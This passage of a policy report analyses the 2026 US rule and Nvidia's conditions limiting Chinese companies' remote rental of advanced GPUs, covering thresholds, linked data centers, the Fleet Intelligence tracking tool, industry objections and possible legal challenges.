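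### Linked data centers

The 12 million TPP can be in one data center or spread across several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole, including over digital links. A neocloud that ran sites in Norway and Finland as one system couldn't avoid the threshold by renting a Chinese company 400 H100s at each.

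If the company instead rented 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers, each set of GPUs would be below the threshold. Together, the 3,500 GPUs could exceed 10^25 FLOP in 90 days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster, which is unlikely even with DiLoCo. It's unclear whether training one model this way would make the sites linked data centers. The definition seems to be written for an operator's own network, and the five operators might not know about one another.

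It is also unclear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. BIS's introduction to the rule and Wiley's summary both refer to computing power for "an entity". Morrison Foerster refers to "companies", and suggests that operators consider keeping the computing that serves customers from the listed countries separate from the rest. If two Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s in the same building, the operator would need a license only if their computing power were counted together.

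### Existing services and the comment period

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a neocloud that needs Nvidia's next chips, but less so for one that plans to run its existing machines until they wear out.

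BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects companies to focus on the size of the threshold and how to add up computing across sites. The firm also disputes some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. BIS could still change the rule, but the deadline is only four weeks after the comment period ends, so operators will probably have to apply before they know whether they need to.

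### Why the rule is a poor check on what customers train

The rule is meant to keep foreign militaries and intelligence services from benefiting from powerful AI. BIS mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. But a Chinese hospital group could rent 1,000 H100s to study X-rays only if its provider had a license, while a German company could rent 32,500 H100s to train a model for cyberattacks without triggering the main part of the rule.

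The license requirement has one exception based on use. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, because BIS considers them less of a security threat. ByteDance might be able to use this exception for some of TikTok's computing. Someone would then have to check that the GPUs were still used to recommend videos and not to train a language model, and providers can't easily check this.

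The rule may also affect a customer who isn't Chinese but is unknown to the provider. The provider has to find out who owns a customer to tell whether it has a Chinese parent, so a company with hidden owners should face more questions than before. But if the documents show a parent in an acceptable country, the provider has no reason under the rule to ask what the customer plans to train.

### Nvidia's conditions for cloud companies

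Nvidia began limiting its customers' Chinese business before the government's rule appeared. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Nvidia was telling data-center partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. A summary of the same report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026), says that Nvidia gave the instruction orally, according to five people familiar with the matter. The instruction applied to customers worldwide, but only to future contracts.

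A percentage cap doesn't limit the size of a training run. A neocloud with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to one Chinese company, more than the worked example requires, and still meet the condition. A neocloud with 500 H100s would break it by renting 300 to a Chinese startup. The condition would have affected Nscale, which got most of its 2025 revenue from ByteDance, but a larger cloud company could have accepted the same customer.

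Some sellers became stricter after the government's rule took effect. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia's chips were refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies. The law allows up to 12 million TPP without a license, so these sellers went further than it required. A complete ban is probably easier to check than a threshold, and it protects sellers if a neocloud's Chinese business grows later.

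On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would apply the government's remote-access rule worldwide and require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for tracking GPUs. The tool lets a customer prove which GPUs it has and where they are, so that BIS can audit them. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the tool is also free, monitors whether the machines are working properly and uses cryptography to verify that nobody has tampered with them.

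Fleet Intelligence should make it harder to move chips to China secretly, which can be very profitable. A B300 system costs about $600,000 on the international market and $2.8 million in China, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Sputnik. But Nvidia doesn't describe the tool as identifying remote users, so apparently neither it nor the company's site visits can show who is using the chips remotely. The tool also needs to cover many more GPUs. It covered just over 100,000 at the end of November, and Megaspeed alone had acquired more than 136,000.

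### Five differences from commercial quotas

| | Commercial quotas | US remote-access rule | Nvidia's 51 percent condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | GPUs or vCPUs | TPP provided to companies from listed countries | Share of a cloud company's services |
| Whether it adds up | Usually only within one account and region | Across linked data centers | Across one cloud company |
| Who faces the check | The account holder | The customer and its owners | The cloud company |
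| Who can waive it | The provider | BIS, by granting a license | Nvidia |
| Whether it survives a surplus | At hyperscalers, but other sellers relax | Yes, unless the government changes it | Unknown |

None of the three limits adds up everything one customer rents. The US rule comes closest, because a customer can't get around it by opening a second account at the same data center, while a second Azure subscription gets its own quota. Nvidia supplies most cloud companies, so it is in a better position to compare them than any single provider, but its condition concerns each company's mix of customers and wouldn't reveal a Chinese company that rented a modest share of each of ten clouds.

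The most important difference is probably who can grant an exception. A provider earns money by raising a quota, while BIS earns nothing from a license. But BIS must follow the government's wider policy, which can change quickly. The government can therefore relax or delay a legal limit for diplomatic reasons, much as a provider raises a quota for a large order. President Trump suggested in November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News.

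A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register also sets a quantity limit. It allows certain chip exports to China only if shipments of a chip to China are no more than half of that chip's US shipments. China's allowance therefore grows when American customers buy more, so the limit reflects concern about American supply as well as about what China could do with the chips. The rule also requires the Chinese buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

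A surplus doesn't change the US rule, but it makes the rule more expensive to obey. At October's price, a provider with 760 idle H100s loses about $50,000 a day by turning away a customer who wants all of them. Banks' experience with reporting rules suggests that some companies will risk breaking the rule until the government punishes one. The effect of a surplus on Nvidia's condition is harder to predict. Nvidia introduced the condition when demand was well above supply and another buyer would take any chips that a neocloud gave up. Nvidia might be less strict if its own chips were unsold.

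The rule may even help some unknown customers during a surplus, because data center operators that lose Chinese tenants could welcome a paying customer from an unrestricted country.

### Objections from industry and the replies

Cloud companies' main complaint is about lost business. A Singaporean group told the Financial Times that the 51 percent condition "will definitely hurt business," a remark also quoted in Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026). The group said it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. This is believable, since Chinese companies dominated the rental market in Southeast Asia. Supporters of the government's rule accept such losses for the sake of security. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said the rule closed loopholes China had exploited for years (Select Committee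 on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

Companies that sell hardware worry about delays. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and that he was concerned about "vilifying an entire region". Yet he supported safeguards that would remove bad customers, and said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. He objects mainly to the five-country license requirement, which covers every shipment of advanced chips to those countries unless an exemption applies. Checking only large customers would cause fewer delays but do less to stop smuggling.

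The American Action Forum, a policy institute, raised a broader objection to earlier bills on remote access. It expected them to limit foreign adversaries' military and AI development, but also to slow innovation in the United States. The November rule's effect on American innovation is uncertain, because American cloud companies may lose Chinese customers abroad, but American AI developers could benefit from cheaper GPUs.

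Other critics question how the government made the rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that issuing it as an "interim final" rule let the government skip the usual public comments beforehand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. The government answers that a 2018 law lets it act without prior notice, and that a long comment period would have given companies time to sign new contracts before the limit applied.

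The new rule may also face a legal challenge, because BIS said for years that cloud access wasn't an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, and Nvidia now supports legislation to give the rule a stronger legal basis. Until Congress acts, the rule's control over chip exports seems more likely to survive a challenge than any attempt to control cloud rental.

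Many lawmakers complain of the opposite, that US controls are too weak. BIS could lower the threshold to 6 million TPP, or about 380 H100s, but a Chinese company could respond by renting from twice as many unrelated providers. Requiring providers to report each large customer's total use to BIS, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes, would address that problem more directly. It would also let BIS see large customers from countries that the rule doesn't restrict.
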